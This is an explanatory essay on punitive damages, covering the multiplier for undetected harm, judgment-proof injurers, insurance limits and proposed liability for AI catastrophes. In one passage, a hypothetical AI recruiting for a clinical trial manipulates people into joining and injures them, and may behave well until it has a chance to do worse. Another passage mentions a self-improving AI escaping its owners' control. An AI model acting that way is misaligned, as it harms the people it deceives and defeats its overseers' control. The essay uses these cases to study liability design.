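# Punitive Damages for Undetected Harm and for Catastrophes No Court Could Hear

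## Why a court might award more than the harm done

Under tort law, one private party can sue another for a wrong other than a breach of contract. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist commits a tort, and so does a surgeon who carelessly leaves a swab inside a patient. The injured party, called the plaintiff, brings the case, and the state need not take part. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, a plaintiff has to show only that each element of the claim is more probable than not. A plaintiff who wins usually receives money, called damages.

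Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's proven loss. If a delivery van wrecks a car worth $20,000, the van's owner pays $20,000, and in theory the car's owner ends up as well off as before. A court may add punitive damages to that sum to punish or deter. American courts generally reserve them for defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, and courts elsewhere award them very rarely. Lawyers and philosophers still disagree about how punitive damages fit with the rest of tort law, since they look like a fine but go to the plaintiff, who usually does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof.

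Economists have a reason for allowing a plaintiff who loses $20,000 to collect $100,000 in some cases. It begins with how the prospect of paying damages affects people before any accident happens.

### How liability leads to precaution

Courts apply two main rules to accidents. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, the standard the court sets. Negligence governs most accidents, and judges keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, its owner pays, even after taking every reasonable precaution.

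The economic case for either rule is that it makes the injurer weigh other people's losses as if they were its own. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard model in a survey of the field, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *r(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *H* the harm if the accident happens. More care means fewer accidents, so *r* falls as *x* rises. The total expected cost to society is

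*x + r(x)H*

and the best level of care, *x\**, is the one that makes this sum as small as possible. At that point a further dollar of precaution would save less than a dollar of expected harm. The best level is therefore not the safest one. A speed limit of five miles an hour would prevent a great many road deaths, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, but food would spoil in the lorries and ambulances would arrive too late.

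Under strict liability, the injurer pays for its own precautions, *x*, and pays *H* whenever an accident happens, so its expected costs are *x + r(x)H*. This is the same sum that society wants to minimize, so a firm that considers only its own costs will choose *x\**. The court only has to measure the harm and does not need to know *x\**.

Negligence can also produce the same level of care. If the court sets due care at *x\**, an injurer that spends that much owes nothing, while one that spends less faces the whole expected harm, so spending *x\** is cheaper. But negligence does not control how much of the activity goes on. A careful driver still causes some accidents, pays for none of them, and so drives more than is worthwhile once those accidents are counted. Weil notes that after a crash, judges and juries consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip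 was worth the risk to other people. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) observe in *Economic Analysis of Law* that the same problem arises with any conduct that courts would find hard to assess, including research and development.

It is uncertain how closely real firms follow this model. An open textbook chapter, CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, reports some consensus that liability makes manufacturers more careful, but also that the size of the effect is disputed and hard to measure, partly because most cases settle privately. Shavell suspects that motorists drive safely mainly because they fear injury or prosecution. The argument is probably strongest for companies that budget for legal risk.

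Taken alone, the model is an argument against punitive damages. Under strict liability, an injurer that expects to pay more than the harm it expects to cause will spend too much on precautions or give up an activity whose benefits exceed its costs. Shavell concludes that punitive damages generally seem socially harmful. His main exception is for injurers who sometimes escape liability.

### What happens when the injurer expects to pay for only part of the harm

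Craswell (1999) gives an example in *Deterrence and Damages*. A firm's operations carry a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of harm, so the expected harm is $60,000. Suppose the firm could spend $6,000 to change its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million of harm. The risk would still be 1%, so the expected harm would fall to $50,000. The change is worth making because it saves society $10,000 in expected harm, which is more than it costs.

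A firm that expects to pay for every leak will make the change, because spending $6,000 reduces its expected damages by $10,000. But suppose the firm pays for only one leak in four. Its expected damages are then $15,000 if it does nothing (1% of 25% of $6 million) and $12,500 if it makes the change. The firm won't spend $6,000 to save $2,500, so the more harmful leak remains possible.

A firm responds to the chance of liability it expects when it decides, so a firm that wrongly thinks it will never pay behaves as though it never will. The exact size of the award matters much less where a firm can avoid all liability by meeting a standard. If courts applied a negligence rule without error, any award large enough to make compliance the cheaper option would lead the firm to comply, and doubling the award would not change its behavior. Craswell's arithmetic applies where some chance of liability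 always remains, either because liability is strict or because courts make mistakes about who was careful.

### Two reasons why nobody pays

In the leak example, waste got into the ground and people suffered, but three times in four the firm paid nothing because nobody noticed the leak, nobody traced it to the firm, nobody sued, or the case was not proved. This is usually called undetected harm, although it includes victims who know who injured them but cannot afford a lawsuit. Shavell argues that a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should face punitive damages, while an injurer who causes harm in plain view should not.

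In *Punitive Damages*, the best-known modern treatment, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm. In outline, the court divides the harm by the chance of being held liable (*p*), so a firm with a one-in-four chance of being held liable pays four times the harm when it is.

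A firm can also expect to pay too little for a harm that has not happened yet, if nobody could collect damages once it did. An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and human extinction would leave no one to bring a suit. Such harms are unlitigable catastrophes, which could not lead to a paid judgment because the defendant would be insolvent or the courts gone. No one has concealed anything, but the people at risk have no claim to bring because they are still unhurt.

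Recent proposals, mostly about advanced AI, would use punitive damages here too. The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, proposed extra damages for AI accidents that share features with a scenario in which a self-improving system escapes its owners' control. The closer the accident came to that outcome, the larger the extra damages would be. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the damages should also include a share of the expected harm from catastrophes that no court could compensate. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil in February 2026 on a framework that includes these awards.

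Both proposals depend on the near miss, an event that did limited harm but could have become a catastrophe. Weil imagines a drug company that puts an AI system in charge of recruiting for a clinical trial. Honest recruitment goes badly, so the system manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Their injuries are ordinary enough for a court to value. But Weil worries that neither the developer nor the drug company intended the deceit, and that a more capable system with the same flaw might behave well until it had a chance to do something far worse. Under his proposal, the plaintiffs' award would reflect that danger as well as their injuries.

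Such an award resembles the one against the firm with the hidden leaks. In both cases, a defendant who has lost one lawsuit pays for more than the loss in that lawsuit, and the stated purpose is to raise what the injurer expects to pay to the level of the harm it expects to cause. Deterrence theory gives this some support. Shavell shows that damages need not match the harm in each case, because an award equal to the average harm gives the injurer the same incentive as one equal to the actual harm. He also shows that a legal ceiling on damages leads to too little care, because the injurer no longer takes the largest losses fully into account. Bankruptcy has much the same effect.

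A court dealing with undetected harm, however, has a real injury in front of it and must estimate the chance that the injurer would have got away with it. A court dealing with a near miss would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and how bad it would have been, without direct evidence of either. In a summary of his paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from risks that never materialised. Courts typically use them, he writes, where the defendant has already done a great deal of harm and most of it is unlikely to produce a successful lawsuit.

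The two gaps also weaken incentives in different ways, as a variation on Craswell's numbers shows. Suppose the firm is certain to be sued over every leak but has only $1.5 million. Its expected payment is $15,000, the same as when it was sued over only one leak in four. But the change in its operations now saves it nothing, because a $5 million leak and a $6 million leak would each cost it the same $1.5 million. Hanson treats the two problems separately, recommending punitive damages where a harm might go unpenalised and compulsory insurance where a harm might exceed the injurer's wealth.

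### Punishment as a rival purpose

All of this assumes that punitive damages are meant to give injurers the right incentives, but the US Supreme Court has mostly treated them as punishment. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, describes a line of decisions, up to the 2008 ruling on the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, in which the Court justified these awards as punishment for morally reprehensible behaviour and as a public message to wrongdoers. Calandrillo thinks this is a mistake and that courts should award punitive damages only where the injurer might have escaped liability, whether or not the conduct was egregious. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, says the Court has "all but rejected" economic deterrence in favour of retribution, but adds that punitive damages are a matter of state law, so state courts and legislatures have some freedom to adopt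 deterrence as their goal.

The choice of purpose affects the size of the award. On the retributive view, a company that openly and maliciously injures one person may deserve heavy punishment. A court concerned only with escape from liability would usually add nothing to compensatory damages, because the company had no real prospect of avoiding the claim. Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages against a corporation punish the right people, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees who were to blame.

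### What remains to be settled

Even if deterrence is the right goal, that alone does not justify a court in making defendants pay for catastrophes. Polinsky and Shavell argue for larger awards on the basis of harm that happened and went unpaid. Extending their reasoning to harm that did not happen, and that nobody could have paid for, requires a separate argument.

If it does carry over, a court would still have to decide which part of the risk to charge for. A developer with enough money and insurance to pay for a fairly large catastrophe already has a financial reason to avoid one of that size. If an award also charged the developer in advance for that loss, the developer could end up paying for the same risk twice.

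## The multiplier for wrongdoers who escape liability

The calculation for harm that goes unpaid is much older than the one for catastrophes, and was first applied to crime. The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria published an early version in the 1760s. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham later stated more explicitly that if offenders often go unpunished, the punishment has to be heavier when it does come. Craswell, who traces the idea to both men, credits much of its prominence in modern economics to Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which dealt with law enforcement by the state. Legal economists such as William Landes, Richard Posner and Robert Cooter applied the same reasoning to torts in the 1980s, and by the end of the 1990s several judges had recognised it as a possible reason for punitive damages.

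Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 article turned the idea into a general test that requires only two facts, the size of the harm and the chance that the injurer would have escaped liability for it. American courts also consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, but neither affects the calculation. A profit-seeking firm will spend $100 to avoid $200 in damages whether it is large or small. Polinsky and Shavell mention one other deterrence-based reason for punitive damages. A person who acts out of malice may gain something from the act that society does not want to count as a benefit, and a larger award can take that gain away.

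### Deriving the award

Calandrillo reproduces the algebra from one of Polinsky and Shavell's footnotes. A court that holds the injurer liable orders it to pay *H/p*, the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. The injurer pays that sum with probability *p* and otherwise pays nothing, so for each accident it expects to pay

*p × (H/p) = H*

Compensatory damages account for *H* of the award. The punitive part is the rest:

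*H/p − H = H(1 − p)/p*

The fraction *(1 − p)/p* is the average number of accidents the injurer gets away with for each one it pays for. The firm with the toxic leaks pays for one leak in four, so this number is three. When a $6 million leak reaches court, the award is $24 million, of which $6 million compensates the victims and $18 million is punitive. The punitive part equals the cost of three similar leaks that the firm did not pay for.

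This restores the firm's reason to spend $6,000 on a change that reduces a leak's harm from $6 million to $5 million. With a multiplier of four, the firm faces an award of $24 million if it does nothing and $20 million if it makes the change. Its expected damages are $60,000 without the change (1% of 25% of $24 million) and $50,000 with it. The change now saves the firm $10,000, the same amount it saves society, so the firm makes it.

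The multiplier grows quickly as *p* falls. An injurer held liable half the time should pay twice the harm, and one held liable 1% of the time should pay a hundred times the harm. The divisor is the chance of being held liable, not the chance of escape. Dividing by the leaking firm's 75% chance of escape would give a multiplier of only 1.33.

### Who counts as having escaped

The formula treats injurers who hide what they did the same as those who escape notice by luck, because an injurer who expects to get away with harm has less reason to prevent it either way. Calandrillo mentions carmakers that repaint cars and pass them off as new, as BMW did in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1996. A factory, by contrast, may be lucky that its pollution is too faint for its neighbours to notice.

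Victims may also know exactly what happened but decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a Motel 6 in Chicago had been renting out rooms full of bedbugs. A brother and sister sued, and the jury gave each of them $5,000 in compensatory damages and $186,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the award. Judge Posner, by then on that court, reasoned that most bitten guests would never sue over so small an injury, and that someone who is caught half the time should pay twice as much. Each plaintiff's total of $191,000 was about 38 times the compensatory damages, which would be the right multiplier if one bitten guest in 38 sued.

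Insolvency does not fit the definition. In the footnote that Calandrillo quotes, Polinsky and Shavell define their probability as that of "being found liable", and a court can find a bankrupt company liable even though it cannot pay. Calandrillo does cite them on judgment-proof defendants, but as a danger of setting damages too high, because a firm that fears a huge award may hand its riskiest work to a contractor with few assets, which then has little reason to be careful. He believes that oil companies have done this since the *Exxon Valdez* verdict and points to the *Prestige*, an ageing single-hulled tanker that sank off Spain in 2002 and cost more than $2 billion to clean up. The example is weaker than he suggests, because a Russian oil trader had chartered the ship from a Liberian company, and Calandrillo offers no evidence that fear of American punitive damages led to the arrangement.

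Polinsky and Shavell's test calls for no multiplier for the *Exxon Valdez* spill. When the tanker hit a reef in Alaska in 1989, the oil was obvious and so was its source. If the probability of liability, *p*, is close to 1, then total damages, *H/p*, are close to the harm, *H*, and the punitive part is close to zero. Supporters of the jury's $5 billion punitive award pointed out that the captain was drunk and that Exxon knew he was an alcoholic. Those facts may show that Exxon deserved punishment, but they did not make it more likely to escape a lawsuit.

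Calandrillo uses a hypothetical oil shipper to show what goes wrong when a court multiplies damages even though no wrongdoer escapes liability. The product costs $20 to supply, and a spill does $100 of harm. Single-hulled ships have a 10% risk of a spill. Double hulls cost $4 and cut the risk to 3%, while triple hulls cost $10 and cut it to 2%. Double hulls are the best choice, with a total cost of $27 including the expected harm. But suppose a court adds $1,000 in punitive damages to the $100. Compared with double hulls, triple hulls now save the shipper $11 in expected damages for an extra $6, so it chooses them and has to charge $52. Customers who value the product at $40 or $50 stop buying it, although supplying them with double-hulled ships would cost society only $27.

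Calandrillo nevertheless thinks that Exxon escaped part of its liability, because maritime law barred claims for several losses, including lost tourist revenue, emotional distress and the fall in the value of fishing boats and permits. He helped write a brief making this argument to the Supreme Court, which rejected it and limited punitive damages to $507.5 million, the same as the compensatory damages. His reasoning is consistent with the theory, since a firm that never pays for a type of loss has no financial reason to prevent it. But the right correction would be to value the excluded losses and add them, and estimating how often oil spills go undetected would not help with that. A court would also have to count the roughly $1.3 billion that Exxon had already paid in fines, restitution and settlements, because a firm decides how careful to be based on the total it would have to pay, regardless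 of which payments the law calls damages.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

Under the right conditions, a court can apply the formula without knowing how careful the injurer was. In the standard model, a firm that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *r(x)*. If it pays *H/p* with probability *p* after each accident, its expected costs are

*x + r(x) × p × (H/p) = x + r(x)H*

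This is again the total that society wants to minimize. The court has used *H* and *p* but neither *x* nor *r(x)*.

Precautions reduce detected and undetected accidents in the same proportion. Suppose a large company has 40 leaks a year and pays for 10 of them. Better maintenance then halves the number of leaks to 20, and the company pays for five. In both years one leak in four reaches court, so a multiplier of four makes the company pay for 40 leaks in the first year and 20 in the second, without the court having to find out how many leaks there were.

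This works only if the leaks that reach court are like the ones that stay hidden. Often they aren't, because people notice large harms more easily than small ones. Suppose half of a firm's leaks each do $1 million of harm and have a 10% chance of leading to liability, while the other half each do $9 million of harm and have a 90% chance. On average the firm is liable half the time, so a court might double the damages in every case. The firm would then expect to pay $8.2 million per leak for harm that averages $5 million, because the doubling falls mostly on large leaks that it would usually have paid for anyway. The court can avoid this by using a separate *p* for each size of leak. It would multiply the damages by ten for a small leak and by only 1.11 for a large one, making either award $10 million.

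The injurer must also be able to pay the larger sum. If the leaking firm had only $10 million, it would pay $10 million whether the court ordered $24 million or $20 million, and a higher multiplier would not make it pay more.

### When careful firms are caught less often

The remaining condition is that *p* stays the same however well the injurer behaves. Craswell doubts this is usually true. Regulators may be less willing to prosecute a firm that is making an honest effort, and it may more easily persuade a court that it met the legal standard. The firm then has a second reason to be careful, because care reduces both the harm and the chance of having to pay for it.

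That reward can be large enough to make a multiplier unnecessary. Suppose the leaking firm's chance of being held liable is 25% if it does nothing but only 10% if it makes the change. With ordinary compensatory damages, its expected payment falls from $15,000 to $5,000. This $10,000 saving exactly equals society's gain from the change, even though the firm usually escapes liability.

Multiplying by *1/p* still gives the right incentive here if the court calculates *p* separately for each defendant. The firm that did nothing gets a multiplier of four and pays $24 million. The firm that made the change gets a multiplier of ten and pays $50 million. Their expected payments are $60,000 and $50,000, so the change again saves $10,000. But the more careful firm pays about twice as much when it loses, which would be hard to explain to a jury. The court also now has to know how careful the defendant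 was, because *p* depends on it.

Legal systems rarely adjust a multiplier in this way. American antitrust law, for instance, triples damages for every defendant. If a court in the leak example used a single multiplier of five, based on an average *p* of 20%, the change would save the firm $50,000, so the firm would be willing to spend up to five times what the change is worth. With a multiplier of four, the change would still save the firm $40,000. Craswell shows that the best single multiplier is usually lower than *1/p* and depends on how fast *p* falls as behaviour improves. His figures for the leak example are as follows.

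| Chance of liability without the change | Chance of liability with the change | Multipliers if set case by case | Best single multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| 25% | 20% | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 25% | 10% | 4 and 10 | 1 |
| 25% | 5% | 4 and 20 | 0.8 |

In the last row, even compensatory damages would make the firm too careful.

These figures leave out a drawback of a low multiplier. In the third row, the firm chooses the right way to operate, but it expects to pay only $5,000 for $50,000 of expected harm, so it has too little reason to consider whether it should run the plant at all. Case-by-case multipliers deal with both problems, because the firm expects to pay for all the harm whatever it does.

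Craswell also considers a fixed fine, the same for every violation. If the change reduces *p* from 25% to 20%, a fine of $20 million gives the firm the right incentive, since its expected payment falls from $50,000 to $40,000. The court then doesn't have to measure the harm in each case. But this works only because *p* falls. If *p* stayed at 25%, the firm would expect to pay the same fine for a $5 million leak as for a $6 million leak and would have no reason to make the change.

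Lawmakers could also tighten the legal standard and leave damages unchanged. Suppose the ideal risk of a leak is 1%, but firms allow 1.5% because they often escape liability. The law could forbid any risk above 0.75%. Firms running a 1.5% risk would then be more obviously in breach and more likely to lose in court, which would push them back towards 1%. Lawmakers could instead reserve very heavy penalties for conduct so reckless that no court would mistake reasonable behaviour for it. Firms that behaved reasonably would have no reason to fear such a penalty, so its exact size would hardly matter.

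Craswell concludes that multiplying damages case by case may be the best method in a fairly small set of situations, and that the choice is harder elsewhere. His criticism is strongest where a court can observe a firm's efforts and tends to reward them. It is weaker for waste dumped secretly at night, where the chance of being caught may have little to do with how much harm the waste does.

### When the award changes who sues

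The chance of being held liable can also depend on the award. Victims are more likely to sue when they expect to gain by it, so a larger award leads some to sue who otherwise would not. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2002) gives a simple example. One victim in ten sues, so the court multiplies damages by ten. The larger award then leads every victim to sue, and the injurer pays ten times the harm.

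Multiplying damages can lead more victims to sue, so the multiplier has to account for that effect. Suppose that half of all victims lose $1,000, the other half lose $100, and suing costs a victim $150. With ordinary compensation only the first group sues, so the probability of liability, *p*, is one-half and the usual formula gives a multiplier of two. But doubling the damages makes the small claims worth $200, so those victims sue as well. The injurer then pays an average of $1,100 per accident, twice the average harm of $550.

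In Hylton and Miceli's model, deterrence is right when the victims who sue keep, after legal costs, as much as all the victims lost. In this example, that requires a multiplier of 1.25. A victim who lost $1,000 receives $1,250, pays $150 in legal costs, and keeps $1,100, which equals that loss plus the $100 lost by a victim who did not sue. Suing over a $100 loss would bring only $125, less than the legal costs, so victims with small claims stay out of court. The injurer pays for the victims' legal costs as well as their injuries because the accident caused both.

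Lawsuits can also cost more than the deterrence they provide is worth. In one of Hylton and Miceli's examples, a $20 precaution reduces the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, and a lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims never sue, the injurer takes no precaution and the expected loss is $75. If they sue, the injurer takes the precaution, and the expected total cost is $20 plus a 25% chance of $222 (the injury plus both sides' legal costs), or $75.50. Society is slightly better off without the lawsuits, even though the precaution by itself is worth taking. A court that wanted to keep total costs down would therefore set the award below $61, so that nobody sued.

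A court that wanted the injurer to bear the full cost of an accident would instead raise the award to $161, a multiplier of 1.61. Together with the injurer's own legal costs, that makes $222. Hylton and Miceli's paper gives a multiplier of 1.38 for this example because it multiplies the injurer's legal costs along with the damages, which their general model does not do. As litigation becomes more expensive, full deterrence requires a higher multiplier, while minimizing total costs requires a lower one. Their simulations suggest that tripling damages, as antitrust law does, would rarely minimize total costs.

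### Putting a number on the chance of liability

All of these methods depend on estimates, and *p* is hard to estimate because victims who never notice an injury leave no record. Errors matter most when wrongdoers are most likely to escape liability. If *p* is 1% and the court estimates it at 2%, the multiplier falls from 100 to 50. If *p* is 50%, an error of one percentage point changes the award by only about 2%.

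Hylton and Miceli roughly estimated suitable multipliers, using data from two RAND Corporation studies of civil litigation. They found that damages in the tort system as a whole should be about double the harm to give full deterrence. The multiplier for car accidents, which made up about half of tort claims, was also about two. For medical malpractice, they found no strong case for multiplying damages. They describe these estimates as preliminary.

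A multiplier of two does not mean that half of all victims sue, since in the example with the $150 legal costs, half of them sued and the right multiplier was only 1.25. The estimates also average very different cases, so a court that doubled damages in every tort case would overcharge injurers who had no chance of escaping liability. The fixed multiplier in antitrust has the same weakness. If the reason for it is uncertain detection, tripling damages makes sense where one violation in three leads to liability, but the law triples damages for published contracts and secret cartels alike.

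The estimates are least informative about the cases for which Polinsky and Shavell most clearly recommend punitive damages, because Hylton and Miceli assume that every victim can identify the injurer and that those who do not sue are put off by the cost. The bitten motel guests fit these assumptions, but people living near a hidden waste dump may not know that anyone has harmed them.

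## Why no court could collect for a catastrophe

Victims of a catastrophe, unlike people who live beside a hidden waste dump, would know that something had harmed them. But the harm might be too large for them to collect damages. As the harm grows, it might exceed first the defendant's assets, then the limits of insurance, and finally what the legal system could survive.

### Damages above the defendant's assets

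Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. The term covers a large company facing a still larger claim as well as a person with no money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows how this affects behaviour with the example of an injurer that has $30,000 in assets and might do $100,000 of harm. It can lose no more than $30,000, so it treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one.

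Let *W* be the injurer's available assets, meaning everything a court could collect from it, including insurance. If *W* is less than *H*, an injurer under strict liability no longer minimizes the full social cost, *x + r(x)H*, but a smaller sum:

*x + r(x)W*

When an injurer's assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, any reduction in risk saves the injurer less than it saves the victims, so the injurer spends too little on care. Shavell shows that injurers take less care as their assets fall, and none at all when their assets are low enough.

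Suppose the injurer with $30,000 has a 10% chance of causing the $100,000 accident and could cut that chance to 5% by spending $2,000. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the expected harm by $5,000. But it reduces the injurer's expected payment by only $1,500 (5% of $30,000), so the injurer doesn't take it. The injurer would need at least $40,000 to lose for the precaution to save as much as it costs.

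The injurer also takes up activities it should avoid. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $3,000 for an activity that does $10,000 of expected harm. If the activity earns it $4,000, it goes ahead, and society loses $6,000 on average. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

Negligence works better here, at least for care. If courts require the precaution, an injurer that takes it owes nothing, so the injurer with $30,000 will spend $2,000 on it to avoid an expected payment of $3,000. Any injurer with more than $20,000 will also comply. But this depends on the court knowing what proper care is, and negligence still does not limit how much of the activity injurers engage in.

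### What a frontier AI developer could pay

The size of claim that would exceed a developer's assets varies by developer, and for some it has changed quickly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether an unexpected $20 billion liability would bankrupt the companies building the most advanced AI systems. He thought this extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He found it plausible for many of the start-ups, including Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, although he thought Anthropic might be able to raise more money.

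Anthropic could now pay $20 billion several times over. It published its finances in October 2026, in the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $131 billion. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. The November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If all of that went to the company, it has about $200 billion.

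Victims could not count on getting all of it. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity, and Tully reports that the company cannot cancel 70% of them by value, or about $441 billion. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would be claiming the same assets as the victims.

On the other hand, a court might reach more than the cash, because the creditors of a bankrupt company can take over the business or sell it. The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That price reflects the profits investors expect, and much of it would probably disappear if the company's product had just caused a disaster. Trout also points out that the assets of AI start-ups are largely algorithms, brands and skilled staff. Algorithms and brands are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and staff can leave.

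*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If suppliers took nothing, $200 billion would cover all of the hurricane damage but only about one-eightieth of the pandemic's cost. On Trout's figures, even the combined net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would be less than a quarter of the pandemic's cost.

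Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the main reason AI companies take too little care. He expects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and rivals' ability to copy safety research without paying for it do more damage. He also notes that the standard model counts only an injurer's current assets and ignores the future profits the injurer would lose in a bankruptcy.

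Liability deters a company more than its cash balance suggests, because shareholders also fear losing the value of their shares. Anthropic's shareholders could lose most of $1.5 trillion in a bankruptcy, even if victims collected far less. But once a disaster is large enough to wipe out the company, shareholders have no further financial reason to care whether it does $2 trillion of harm or $20 trillion.

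### Damages above what insurers will cover

Insurance usually increases what a court can collect. Trout finds that the largest property and casualty policies, which cover physical damage and legal liability, pay out a few billion dollars. Airlines and nuclear operators buy policies of this size. Some companies hold several, but he estimates that no company can buy more than $20 billion of coverage in total.

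Weil, who proposed the near-miss awards, mentions a similar limit of about $10 billion for existing policies, but in his 2024 paper he mentions a much higher one, $1 trillion. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in the 2023 data that Trout uses. That surplus backs all their policies on cars, homes and businesses, so they could not commit nearly all of it to one AI company. The $1 trillion limit therefore makes sense only as a guess about what a future arrangement could cover, probably with government help.

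AI developers seem to have much less insurance than even the lower limits. Semafor reported that OpenAI had insured itself against emerging AI risks for as much as $300 million, although accounts of the figure differed. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. That settlement resolved an ordinary commercial dispute and was less than a tenth of Trout's $20 billion.

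Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to Elias Mercer's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning alone would be weak evidence. But it agrees with Trout's estimates, made independently a year earlier.

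Coverage also depends on the type of harm. Many existing policies, including cyber and general liability insurance, already cover ordinary losses that involve AI, as EconoFact notes. Some insurers have tried to exclude such losses, though it can be hard to prove that AI played a part in, say, a cyberattack. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) considers the trend serious enough to call for government action. The gap in coverage is already wide for catastrophes. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any single claim well below the policy's overall limit.

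The richest developers can pay for larger disasters than their insurers can, so insurance would add little to what victims could collect from them. Trout thinks no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. A policy that size would greatly increase what a small start-up's victims could collect. But Anthropic has about $200 billion in cash, so a full set of policies would raise the total only to about $220 billion.

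### Harm that leaves no court or no plaintiff

Some catastrophes would make lawsuits impossible. Anthropic says in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If everyone died, nobody could sue. If many people survived but their government did not, they would have a claim but no court to hear it. The developer's wealth or insurance would not help in either case.

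A developer with $200 billion would pay $100 billion for a disaster that did $100 billion of harm, but only $200 billion for one that did $1 trillion, and nothing for one that destroyed the courts. Suppose it could afford to remove either a 1% chance of the $100 billion disaster or a 1% chance of human extinction, but not both. Removing the first risk would reduce its expected damages by $1 billion, while removing the risk of extinction would not reduce them.

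Developers have other reasons to avoid extinction, since it would kill their executives and shareholders too. But people who weigh only their own lives leave out billions of others, and competition can weaken even the motive to protect themselves. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots, then realised that they would arrive whether or not he built them, and chose to take part. Someone who reasons this way may accept a risk to his own life because he thinks he would face it anyway.

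Governments often step in when private money runs out. They have backed terrorism insurance and nuclear operators. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that they cannot credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster. For a disaster on the scale of the pandemic, public money might compensate many of the victims, but it would not make the developer more careful. Trout adds in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is existential.

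### Where the usual remedies stop working

Shavell ended his 1986 article with a list of remedies for judgment-proof injurers. Most either increase the money available to pay damages or apply before the harm happens.

He begins with compulsory liability insurance, since injurers with few assets have little reason to buy it themselves. If the injurer with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of its premium would cover losses it would not otherwise bear. A law requiring full cover makes it pay for the entire risk in advance. In the earlier example, a fair premium would be $10,000 without the precaution and $5,000 with it. The injurer would spend $2,000 on the precaution to save $5,000 on the premium, and it would give up the activity if the profit did not cover both the premium and the precaution.

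This depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured customer gains nothing from taking care. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy. It might cut back on safety inspections it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at stake.

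Besides setting a price, insurers can also insist on precautions. An essay published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains this using fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects the houses next door, a benefit its owner may ignore. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection, so it has more reason to insist on fireproofing. Trout similarly recommends a law requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. An insurer that a single company owns and uses only for itself would not satisfy the law. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

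However it is designed, private insurance cannot make a developer pay for losses beyond what insurers will cover, currently about $20 billion. It could reduce larger risks only if the precautions insurers demand against smaller disasters also prevent bigger ones. Trout expects this to happen to some extent where the two kinds of risk are correlated.

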